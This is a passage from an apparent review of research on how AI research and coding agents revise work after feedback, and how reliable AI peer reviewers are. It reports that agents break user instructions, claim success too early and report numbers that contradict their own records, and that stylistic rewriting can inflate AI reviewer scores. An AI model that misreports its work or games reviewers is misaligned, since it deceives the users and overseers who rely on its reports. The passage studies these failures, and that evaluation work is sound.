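where h is the share of faulty studies in which the reviewer finds the fault, and c is the added chance that the agent then fixes it. Similarly, f is the share of sound studies in which the reviewer alleges a serious fault that isn't there, and y is the added chance that the agent then abandons its correct result.

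If the reviewer finds 60% of real faults and the agent fixes half of those, r is 0.30. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 20% of sound studies and the agent gives in to half of those objections, d is 0.10. These are the rates from the table above, and they give a break-even point of 25%.

An agent that always does what the reviewer wants would raise r to 0.60 and d to 0.20, and the break-even point would still be 25%. Greater willingness to accept criticism makes the gains and losses larger but doesn't change which agents benefit. An agent that still fixes half of the real faults but gives in to only a tenth of the false ones has a break-even point of about 6%. Tests should therefore measure how well an agent tells sound criticism from unsound, which requires including both kinds.

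### A small test plan

The three designs fit into one experiment with 40 short studies. Each study should take an agent an hour or two and have a main result that the tester knows, for example because the tester generated the data. The studies should be new, so the agent can't recall the answers from its training.

In 20 of the studies, the tester plants one fault that changes the main result, such as a hand-picked sample or test data that leaked into training. The other 20 are sound. The agent receives each study as a draft with its code, data and log, then continues in two separate copies. One gets a review, and the other gets only an instruction to improve the work. Both have the same time and budget.

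For the faulty studies, the review identifies the fault and explains why it matters, but doesn't give the corrected result. For the sound studies, it alleges an equally serious fault that the agent could disprove from the files. Both kinds of review should have the same length, tone and number of minor findings, so the agent has to judge the criticism by its content. Attributing half of each kind to an expert would show whether apparent authority changes the response.

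Someone who doesn't know which copy had the review then checks whether the main result is right. In the faulty studies, a caveat about the planted fault does not count as a fix. In the sound studies, a correct result counts as lost if the agent withdraws it or replaces it with a wrong one. The tester records unnecessary caveats separately.

The results might look like this:

| Outcome | Without a review | With a review | Difference |
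|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty studies: the agent fixes the main result | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | +40 points |
| Sound studies: the agent loses the main result | 1 of 20 (5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | +25 points |

With only 20 studies in each group, the 95% margins of error are about 28 points for the first difference and 22 for the second, so the test can detect a large effect but can't rank two similar agents. Running every study three times would reduce the effect of luck, but adding studies would help more, since 20 planted faults cover only a few of the ways research goes wrong.

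The two differences are estimates of c and y. Multiplying c by the share of real faults the reviewer finds gives r, and multiplying y by the share of sound studies it wrongly objects to gives d. If those shares are 60% and 20%, r is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and d is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so reviews break even when about 17% of the agent's studies are faulty. Reviews would add about five correct results per hundred studies if a third were faulty when the review arrived, but would reduce the number by about two if only a tenth were.

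## Revising long reports and code over several rounds

The tests in the previous section score one answer or one main result, so they can't show whether a revision harms other parts of the work. A long report contains dozens of claims, numbers and sources. An agent that rewrites it to address one criticism may lose something the reviewer liked, and may undo its own fix in the next round.

### How to score a round

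In a hypothetical example, a client has a checklist of 40 items that a market report should cover. The first draft covers 30 of them, and a reviewer requests the missing ten. The second draft adds eight of those ten but no longer covers three of the original 30.

- Share of requests met = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%
- Break rate = satisfied items lost ÷ items satisfied before = 3 ÷ 30 = 10%
- Net gain = requests met − satisfied items lost = 8 − 3 = 5 items

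The share of requests met is misleading on its own. It would still be 80% whether the agent had broken nothing or had broken 12 items and left the report worse than before. Users are also most likely to notice this figure, because they check what they asked for and may not reread the rest.

The break-even rule for whole tasks in the previous section also applies to the items in one report, so gains shrink in later rounds. In the second round, five items are unmet and 35 are satisfied. If the agent again meets 80% of the unmet items and breaks 10% of the satisfied ones, the expected gain is only 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 × 35 = 0.5 items. In general, if the agent meets a share m of the unmet items and breaks a share b of the satisfied ones, the expected gain falls to zero when the satisfied share reaches m / (m + b), which here is 89%, or about 36 of the 40 items.

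Net gain counts all items equally, so a scorer should also check whether a lost item was essential. A count of the earlier fixes still in place after the second round is also useful.

### Requests for missing content

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both what deep research agents fix and what they damage when they revise their reports. These agents search the web and write long reports with citations. The paper's test, Mr Dre, uses questions with expert-written checklists, which average 13 to 26 items depending on the question collection.

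GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each item was absent from the first draft, partly covered or fully covered. A model then turned an item that was not fully covered into a plausible user request. Other requests concerned only the format, such as adding a short summary at the top, and should not have changed the content. For comparison, the agents also revised their reports after being told only to reflect on them.

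Two of the paper's authors checked 100 of the simulated requests and judged all of them natural and at least 90% specific to the draft. They also checked the judge's before-and-after grades for 30 items it had marked as damaged, and agreed with about 96% of them. That makes false alarms unlikely, but it doesn't show how much damage the judge missed.

| Agent | Content requests met | Break rate, content | Format requests met | Break rate, format | Break rate, reflection only |
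|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 98.5% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 85.5% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 91.1% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 94.3% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 94.9% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

Chen and colleagues report that 16% to 28% of covered items got worse after revision, including those that went from full to partial coverage. This range matches each agent's average over the three kinds of feedback. It does not measure the share of revisions that did damage.

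The agents met more than 90% of the content requests, yet four of the five agents' reports covered less after revision. Each request concerned a single item. If a report covers 15 items and the agent damages 30% of them while meeting a request, the report gains one item and loses all or part of four or five. In one case, the user asked only for more varied sentence lengths in a report about Palantir, and the agent dropped a paragraph of the company's history.

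Agents did less damage and improved coverage more when one message contained several requests, which is a reason to send findings together instead of one per round. But in the shadow evaluations, agents given long lists treated serious and minor points about equally, so the reviewer should still mark the most important ones.

Chen and colleagues also had the agents revise their reports three times in a row on 75 questions, with one new content request each time. The agents continued to meet about 90% of the newest requests, but Sonar's final reports satisfied only 66% of all the requests it had received, even though the earlier requests were still in its context. In the last revision, the agents still broke about 20% to 30% of the items they had already covered.

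The researchers tried two remedies on two of the agents. In the first, they turned the request into a step-by-step edit plan and told the agent to change nothing else. In the second, they gave the report to a separate reviser, a smaller model with web search. For content requests, the OpenAI agent's break rate fell from 29.6% to 16.1% with the plan and 10.7% with the reviser. DR Tulu's fell from 25.6% to 14.1% and 9.5%. Both remedies helped much less with format requests.

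The attempted fixes didn't solve the problem with citations. The share of the OpenAI agent's cited claims that were supported by their sources fell by 22 percentage points after an ordinary revision and by 30 points with the reviser. A reader who checked only whether the content was still there would have missed this decline.

These agents used models that are now old. A trial with the stronger o3 version of OpenAI's agent still had a break rate of 19% for content requests, but it covered just ten questions.

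### Criticism of how the agent did the research

Criticizing an agent's sources or scope is closer to what a referee does than asking it to add a specific topic, because the agent has to find the missing material itself. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of criticism on 50 research tasks in fields such as finance, law and medicine.

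A model looked for patterns in which checklist items each report had met and missed. For example, if a report covered a topic in general but missed most of the specific facts, the model could infer that the research was too shallow. It then wrote a critique around two or three themes, with guidance on where to research in more depth and what kinds of evidence to look for. The critique did not name particular documents or repeat the checklist.

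Three models revised their reports twice in response to such critiques, using LangChain's Open Deep Research scaffold. Each also made a separate first revision after being told to reflect, without receiving a critique.

| Model | Feedback | Unmet items newly met | Satisfied items lost | Net gain, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reflection only | 15.4% | 12.9% | +62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | First critique | 34.8% | 14.5% | +267 |
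| GPT-4.1-mini | Second critique | 27.5% | 18.6% | +26 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reflection only | 15.6% | 14.7% | +13 |
| GPT-4.1 | First critique | 36.9% | 16.9% | +208 |
| GPT-4.1 | Second critique | 27.2% | 23.6% | −62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reflection only | 26.2% | 16.0% | +1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | First critique | 39.6% | 13.4% | +135 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Second critique | 31.5% | 9.0% | +74 |

The first critique raised scores by 8 to 15 points out of 100. The agents ran more searches and cited more sources, so they revised their approach, not just their wording. They also searched more when told to reflect without a critique, but they mostly failed to search for the right things.

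The second critique did much less. The formula above partly explains this. If GPT-4.1 kept meeting 27.2% of unmet items and losing 23.6% of satisfied ones, its reports would settle at about 54% of items satisfied. They had already reached 62%, and they fell to 59% after the second critique.

DeepSeek's advantage came mainly from keeping more of its earlier work. The scaffold makes the agent write a new report each time instead of editing the old one. In the last revision, DeepSeek kept 54% of its earlier citations, compared with 27% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek also read far more text, which made its approach expensive.

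The same kind of critique led to different results on two of GPT-4.1's tasks. In one, the agent wrote a general survey of deepfake detection, and the reviewer asked for specific systems, the texts of laws and measured results. The agent found many of these, and the report's score rose from 50 to 79.

The other task was to analyze the cash that the exchange operator CME Group generates. The agent had used annual figures from other websites, and the critique told it to use the company's quarterly filings. The agent accepted the criticism and changed its method. It found some of the filings but declared a crucial figure unavailable, so several calculations failed. It also replaced a correct profit figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million note from its list of debts. The report's score fell from 14 to 10.

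There is no good evidence that agents handle criticism of method worse than requests for additions. The figure of 35–40% for items newly met is not comparable with Mr Dre's 90%, because it is a share of everything the report had missed, while Mr Dre counted only the items the user had asked for. Sabharwal and colleagues left a direct comparison for future work.

Both studies tested GPT-4.1-mini in LangChain's scaffold. It lost 15% of satisfied items after criticism of its method, compared with 39% after a content request. The comparison is weak because the questions differed and only Mr Dre counted partial losses. In the newer study, a model that had seen the marking wrote the critiques, so an ordinary reviewer's critiques might help less.

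The gains may also depend on what a reviewer can ask for. *HLER* (2026) describes a system whose agents write economics papers and revise them after AI reviews. Over 12 runs, the reviewer's clarity scores rose by 2.1 points out of 10, while its novelty scores rose by only 0.3.

### Damage in code and data projects

Editing itself can damage a document, whatever the criticism. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and merging it again. After 20 edits, the three best models of the time had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

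More recent models still damage their own work when they revise it, but the cause is often practical. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each found a dataset, analysed it and wrote a short paper. Software then ran each project from scratch, a grader model scored it on 26 items, and the model that wrote it revised it. Each project went through two such revisions.

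The writers had 3,564 chances to improve an item with less than full marks. They changed a relevant file in 76% of these cases, and the item's score then rose in 47% of those and fell in 6%. A relevant change was followed by a higher score in about 36% of all cases (0.76 × 0.47), so counting every relevant change as a fix would roughly double the figure.

In 35 of the 294 revisions, the writer changed nothing. In 26, a project that had worked no longer ran. In 24 of those 26, the session stopped before the writer chose to end it, mostly because it ran out of time or tool calls. When writers ended the session themselves, they broke only 2 of 115 working projects.

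One of the broken fixes began with a paper that had scored 99% and received a single comment, about its discussion section. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote that section with a short script that also corrupted two formatting commands. It spent its remaining tool calls on repairs and never checked that the paper still compiled, and the score fell to 89%.

Alexander also gave the writers the same extra time and tool calls without feedback. Opus 5.5 finished at 93% without feedback and 94% with it, and GPT-6 Sol at 92% and 93%. Both had started near the top of the scale, so they had little room to improve. Feedback helped GPT-6 Luna more, which finished at 78% without it and 87% with it. It helped Claude Haiku 4.5 most (8% without, 45% with), because the grader pointed out that Haiku had made up its data.

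### When users correct a coding agent

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118, and human reviewers who checked a sample confirmed 93% as genuine.

The conversation showed that the problem was solved in only 1,504 of these episodes, or 9%. In those episodes, the agent fixed the problem after an objection 91% of the time, the developer took over 6% of the time, and the agent corrected itself 3% of the time.

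The 91% only shows who fixed the problems that were visibly fixed. The outcome of the other 14,614 episodes is unknown, partly because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that a fix worked. The study therefore can't show how often agents followed, ignored or later undid a correction.

It does show what developers objected to. In 38% of episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, sometimes after repeated objections. In 23%, it had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In 4%, it had lost track of an earlier decision, for example by restoring an old page design.

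Problems became less frequent over time, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. Most sessions also go reasonably well. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied some of the conversations, a model rated 87.5% of sessions 50 or higher for success.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used corrections from real coding sessions in a controlled test of whether six models would follow them in 19 new tasks. The models complied with 31.6% of the users' preferences without a reminder, 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt, and 70.1% when software also checked the work against each relevant rule. Sometimes an agent acknowledged a correction and repeated it in its plan, but still violated it in the finished work.

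An agent can also undo a correction within the same run. *SecondChance* (2026) found that agents that had help from a plan later undid their correction in 13 of 84 corrected runs on a function-calling test. On two other tests, the figures were 4 of 58 and 1 of 26, making the overall rate 11%.

A fix that lasts to the end of a run may still have been luck. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes agents that were given the same task again after repairing a mistake. The ordinary agent's repairs held through a second encounter 52.4% of the time and through a third 42.9% of the time. When the agent stored a lesson from each mistake, the figures were 76.9% and 67.3%.

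Outdated feedback is a separate risk when an agent revises its work many times. In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a small coding model had to revise programs that were already correct. It broke 34 of 135 when its evidence about the code was outdated, compared with 4 of 135 when the evidence was current. A review of an early draft could do similar harm if the agent rereads it after fixing the problem.

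Agents also seem to find it harder to remove material than to add it. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) reports that the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79% of tasks that required only deleting code. When the models failed, they mostly left in code they should have deleted. Opus 4.8 also wrote the papers in the shadow evaluations, which accumulated so many caveats that an expert could hardly follow the text. The same weakness may have contributed, although deleting code is different from cutting prose.

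## Checking the reviewer

An agent that ignores a finding has made a mistake only if the finding was right. If an agent fixes 20 small problems but leaves the fatal one, the reviewer may be partly to blame for not making clear which problem mattered most. So to judge an agent's response, we need to check whether the reviewer's findings were correct and whether their importance was clear.

### The reviews in the shadow evaluations

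In their self-reviews, the agents mostly gave a "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than either expert's. Kirgis and colleagues think better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change their approach instead of making small revisions. This is plausible because a "Weak Reject" suggests a paper is close to acceptance, so a few repairs and caveats are a reasonable response.

The agents' reviewers also disagreed with each other. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the self-reviews and the other external tools were far more critical. One comment was that a draft "reads as a converted internal document", and another was that the results depended on conditions with a single observation. Both agents gave too much weight to the Stanford tool's verdict and cited it in their final reports. To weigh conflicting reviews properly, an agent needs to know how accurate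 each reviewer usually is, which it can't learn from the reviews.

### What a rejection is worth

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI research has a generator-verifier gap, meaning that models are better at judging research than producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews as a training signal to improve research agents quickly. Their evidence is that AI reviewers kept rejecting two papers that deserved rejection. But Kirgis and colleagues add that, because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether the reviewers recognised poor quality or would have rejected any paper.

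The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that weak and strong papers are equally common, and that a reviewer rejects a share w of the weak ones and a share s of the strong ones. Then

chance that a rejected paper is weak = w / (w + s)

The table applies this to three invented reviewers. Before the review, the chance that a paper is weak is 50%.

| Reviewer | Weak papers rejected | Strong papers rejected | Chance that a rejected paper is weak | Chance that an accepted paper is weak |
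|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects nearly everything | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Selective | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| Accepts nearly everything | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |

A rejection from the harshest reviewer raises the chance that a paper is weak by only one percentage point, while a rejection from the selective reviewer raises it by 26. Yet both reject 95% of weak papers, so testing them only on weak papers wouldn't reveal this difference. The test must also include papers known to be good.

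Repeated rejections don't remove the problem. Even if the reviews were independent, ten rejections from the harshest reviewer would raise the chance only to 63%, while two from the selective reviewer would raise it to 91%. Ten reviews of successive drafts by the same model are not independent, so they provide even less information.

The most lenient reviewer has the opposite weakness. It rejects so rarely that its acceptances are almost meaningless, though its rejections are informative. If the Stanford tool is similar, the acceptances the agents cited are its least useful verdicts.

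Choosing papers that are known to be good takes care, because one conference acceptance is weak evidence of quality. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Papers that several experts rated highly are a safer choice. They should also be too recent to be in the reviewing model's training data, and similar in length and format to the agent's papers.

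Twenty good papers are enough for a rough check of the reviewer. If it rejects six of them, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points, which rules out a rejection rate of 90% but not one of 45%. The same papers show how often the reviewer alleges a serious fault in sound work, which is the rate f from the earlier section on controlled tests. In the shadow evaluations, the human papers on the same two questions would be natural candidates, since topic could not explain a difference in the verdicts.

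### Strict and lenient reviewers

AI reviewers differ so much in strictness that a verdict is hard to interpret without knowing the reviewer's record. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six of them on the same 150 papers. Four rated between 80% and 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher. The other two, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, rated only 7% to 17% that highly. None of the six came close to ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4% of valid submissions.

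The models also disagreed about which papers were better. The rank correlation between two models' ratings, which is 1 if they put the papers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. But when a language model reviewed the same paper twice, its ratings differed by less than one point on average. A second review from the same model will therefore usually agree with the first, even if the first was wrong.

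Telling a lenient model to be strict may not make it more discerning. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compared five AI reviewers' ratings of 120 papers with the official ICLR scores. With a standard prompt, all five scored the papers higher than the human reviewers did, by 0.4 to 2.9 points on average. With a strict prompt, three scored them lower than the humans did and one scored them about the same.

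With the strict prompt, the most generous model, from Google's Gemini 3.5 family, lowered its average rating from 7.7 to 6.5. Its rank correlation with the human scores barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.46, so the prompt didn't help it tell good papers from bad ones.

A realistic acceptance rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model could accept the right share of papers and still pick the wrong ones. In *All Accept, No Reject*, Verma and Landrum (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts. Two of them, o3 and GPT-5, accepted roughly 67%, about the same share as human reviewers had, while the others accepted more than 98%.

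### Whether the findings are correct

A direct way to test a reviewer is to plant errors in real papers and count how many it detects. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did this with 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They made four copies of each paper and left one unaltered to measure false alarms. The other three usually contained four errors each: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the results. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

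The table covers some of the 12 systems and shows the share of planted errors each one found. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report. The detailed prompt gave instructions for each type of check.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
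| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | Not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on reviews | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical themselves, and it combines models from three companies. The Stanford tool was at a disadvantage because it reads only the first 15 pages.

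The detailed prompt helped Gemini and Claude Code most, and both found more than twice as many errors with it. In the astrophysics reviews, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts with the detailed prompt and none with the short one, although it had the same tools both times. The self-reviewers in the shadow evaluations had instructions closer to the short prompt, so more specific instructions might have helped them find more errors.

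Even with detailed instructions, Claude Code never downloaded the papers that a manuscript cited, although it could. Skepthical's software requires this step, and Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Claude Code found 26.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned more of that literature in training. Building an important check into the scaffold is therefore safer than leaving it to the reviewer.

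For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in the clean copies were clearly false, but the share of papers with a false alarm can be higher. Skepthical's rate of 2.8% in astrophysics means about three false alarms among 106 reported problems, which could affect as many as three of the 15 papers. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an agent should check such an objection before changing anything.

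Newer models do better, at least on clinical papers. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a test of 15 models led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The models reviewed three papers with planted errors from a 2008 study. The 607 human reviewers in that study had found 27% of the errors on average. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest model found more than half.

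The figure for human reviewers may be too low, because nobody had asked them to list every error, and some may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model continues checking after it finds an error.

Planted errors have definite locations and right answers, unlike the worst faults in the shadow evaluations, which were a conclusion that went far beyond the evidence and the lack of a new contribution. Zubeldia and colleagues say their test does not cover novelty, missing controls or whether the experiments were adequate. An expert has to judge criticisms of this kind directly.

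Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, provide a good model for checking a reviewer. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Anyone checking a research agent can ask the same three questions about each criticism, ideally before seeing how the agent responded.

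On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 and the other two AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. Most of the incorrect ones came from a poor grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long papers, or exaggerating minor issues.

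An agent that accepts every finding is likely to accept some bad ones. The agents in Fujimura's runs adopted all 40 of their reviewer's findings at least in part. That reviewer had rerun the studies, so its findings may have been unusually reliable, but the agents could also have accepted them without checking.

Kim and colleagues also developed the CMU Paper Reviewer, which the agents in the shadow evaluations used alongside the Stanford tool. By the same criteria, 95.5% of its findings were good, compared with 59.8% for Stanford's. A comparison by someone who built neither tool would be better, but this one is consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' view that the agents relied on the wrong reviewer.

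A simpler approach is to ask people which of two reviews they prefer. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a Harvard study in which former journal editors compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts. They preferred the AI review in 87% of the comparisons, although they saw only ten pairs. Such a preference shows that a review looks useful, but an editor who hasn't checked the paper can't know whether every criticism is right.

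### What AI reviewers miss together

Using several AI models as reviewers may not fix one model's blind spots, because their reviews overlap. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Still, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human had raised.

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested a larger panel in December 2026. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that they used eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, to review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the ratings of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

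When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not become more consistent with the human ratings. Someone who saw only the final ratings would have thought the panel was more certain, though it was no more accurate by this measure. Each AI reviewer should therefore finish its review before it sees any others.

Wei and colleagues also had nine AI models decide whether to accept papers based on the reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The comparison favours human reviews, because the conferences had presumably used those same reviews to make their decisions. Similarly, a weakness that human reviewers identified may not be real, and the main count of missed weaknesses doesn't credit the models for problems that only they noticed.

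An agent may also be able to raise its score without improving the research. Ananya (2026) covered this problem in a July *Science News* article, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a language model rewrote papers without changing their substance, and AI reviewers then gave them higher scores. The paper's main experiments used only two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

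Anyone who uses a review score to track an agent's progress can test whether the reviewer rewards style. Before the agent revises its paper, another model rewrites a copy for style alone, and the reviewer scores both versions. If the copy scores half a point higher than the original, a half-point gain after the agent's own revision is not evidence of better research.

### Whether the importance is clear

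The self-reviews in the shadow evaluations listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, so they didn't show how much the serious ones mattered.

AI reviewers may be especially prone to this because of where they look for faults. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), almost all the models tested drew more than half of their criticisms from appendices. For human reviewers, the share was 8.4%, but it rose to 27.6% after newer models came out, perhaps because people copied points from AI reviews. A fault in an appendix can be fatal, but authors usually put the evidence for their main claim in the body of the paper.

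To check severity, an expert can rate each finding without seeing how the reviewer ranked it. *PaperCritic* (2026) describes separate scales for three things people easily confuse: whether a criticism is sound, how directly it challenges one of the paper's claims (from unrelated to a direct challenge), and how severe it is (from negligible to significant). For example, an objection to the font size in a figure can be sound without affecting any claim.

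Experts will not always agree on these ratings. When three experts rated 226 criticisms of seven papers for PaperCritic, their agreement with each other was 0.597, slightly lower than their agreement with a language model, which was 0.624. Two experts should therefore rate the findings, and if they disagree about whether a finding is fatal, it would be unfair to expect the agent to have known whether it was.

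A ranked list makes the important points easier to find. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) grouped similar AI comments on 20 computer-architecture submissions and ranked the groups. The top ten groups covered 56% of the human reviewers' concerns that the AI had caught, compared with 28% for ten groups chosen at random. The other 44% of those concerns were further down the list.

Another test is to show the review to someone who hasn't read the paper and ask which finding to address first. If the reader can't tell, the review hasn't made the priority clear, even if every finding is correct. If the reader immediately picks the fatal fault, the agent has less excuse for starting with minor fixes such as captions.

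### The paper alone, or the code and records as well

A reviewer who sees only the paper can judge its reasoning, and that was enough to find the central fault in the TabPFN paper. But the reviewer can't check whether the paper's numbers match what the agent ran.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave its AI judge the code and logs as well as the papers. In this benchmark, mentioned earlier, nine models wrote 135 papers on open scientific problems. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times, and a criterion counted as met only if the judge marked it as met in at least three of the four gradings.

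Of the 114 papers that failed the integrity check, 90 did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many had more than one of these problems. A reviewer with only the PDF could have confirmed few of them. However, Lee and colleagues did not have PDF-only reviewers grade the same papers, so the benchmark doesn't show how many problems those reviewers would have missed.

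An agent's own checks are a poor substitute for an outside review. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 of the runs by hand and found that the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work in 58 of them. In one run, Claude Fable 5 accidentally left four planned experiments out of the list it used to launch its runs. It then used the same list to check whether everything was finished, and the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete. To catch this mistake, a reviewer would need to compare the results with the original plan instead of relying on the agent's list.

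In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement, then documented the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its method had missed the target for data efficiency and performed worse on all three new materials, then wrote the paper. These agents had found the problems themselves, so distrust of a reviewer can't explain why they didn't fix them.

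Access to the files doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of the benchmark's papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For instance, a paper might report 91% accuracy for its final model when that figure belongs to an earlier one.

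A reviewer who only searches the files for a number can approve a claim that attributes it to the wrong source. This simple check accepted between 87% and 95% of misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also uses the surrounding text to identify a number's source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 approvals (92%), but it could approve only about a quarter of all the numbers tested. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the correct numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

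The pass rate also depended heavily on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model grade 30 of the papers with the original instructions and criteria, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. A pass rate from a single AI judge is therefore better for comparing agents than for estimating how many papers are trustworthy.

A number that a reviewer can't trace may still be correct. The annotators could trace 57% of the numbers that the stricter program did not approve in one sample, and 72% in the other. An agent that withdrew or hedged every untraced number would weaken many sound results. A reviewer should therefore distinguish numbers that the records contradict from numbers the reviewer could not trace, and ask the agent to identify the source of each untraced number before changing the claim.

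## Finding the cause and changing the review process

An agent may respond to a correct and clearly ranked review by only adding caveats. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewers repeatedly identified the central faults, but neither agent started again with a new approach. Improving the reviews will solve this problem only if poor reviews caused it.

Kirgis and colleagues describe the failure as a lack of creative problem solving, because that is what the task required. Some of the coauthors instead blame faulty reasoning, short-sightedness, or "epistemic lock-in", meaning fixation on an early belief.

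### Rival explanations

An agent that lacks creativity may know that its approach has failed but be unable to think of another. This explanation fits the TabPFN run, where the agent ran out of ideas after six attempts. It fits the Personas run less well, because that agent never tried two of the three methods in its plan.

Poor judgment would mean that the agent can't tell a serious objection from a minor one, or adequate evidence from inadequate. In a basic example from Trehan and Chopra, their system went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline, the standard method used for comparison, performed 95% below the published level, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

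Fixation on an early belief explains the logs less well. The TabPFN agent dropped six approaches in 14 hours and held on only to the conclusion it drew from their failure. An agent in *SailSearch* (2026), a project on hard optimisation problems, similarly gave up on whole families of approaches after small failed tests. Both agents abandoned approaches too quickly and took too long to question the conclusions they drew from the failures.

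A short-sighted agent makes the next small improvement without considering how much it could do in the time left. The TabPFN agent had spent a little over two hours on each approach, so its remaining 100 hours were enough for about 40 more. If each had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If each idea had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was still 33%. The real chance was probably lower, because later ideas are often weaker and resemble earlier ones, but the agent had little reason to treat the question as settled. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work much more slowly.

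The task may also have encouraged caveats, because the agents had to produce a paper. They lost track of instructions as compaction shortened their context. Both acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run but later ignored them, and both exceeded the nine-page limit. They could lose track of a review in the same way, but that can't explain a caveat that an agent adds right after reading the review.

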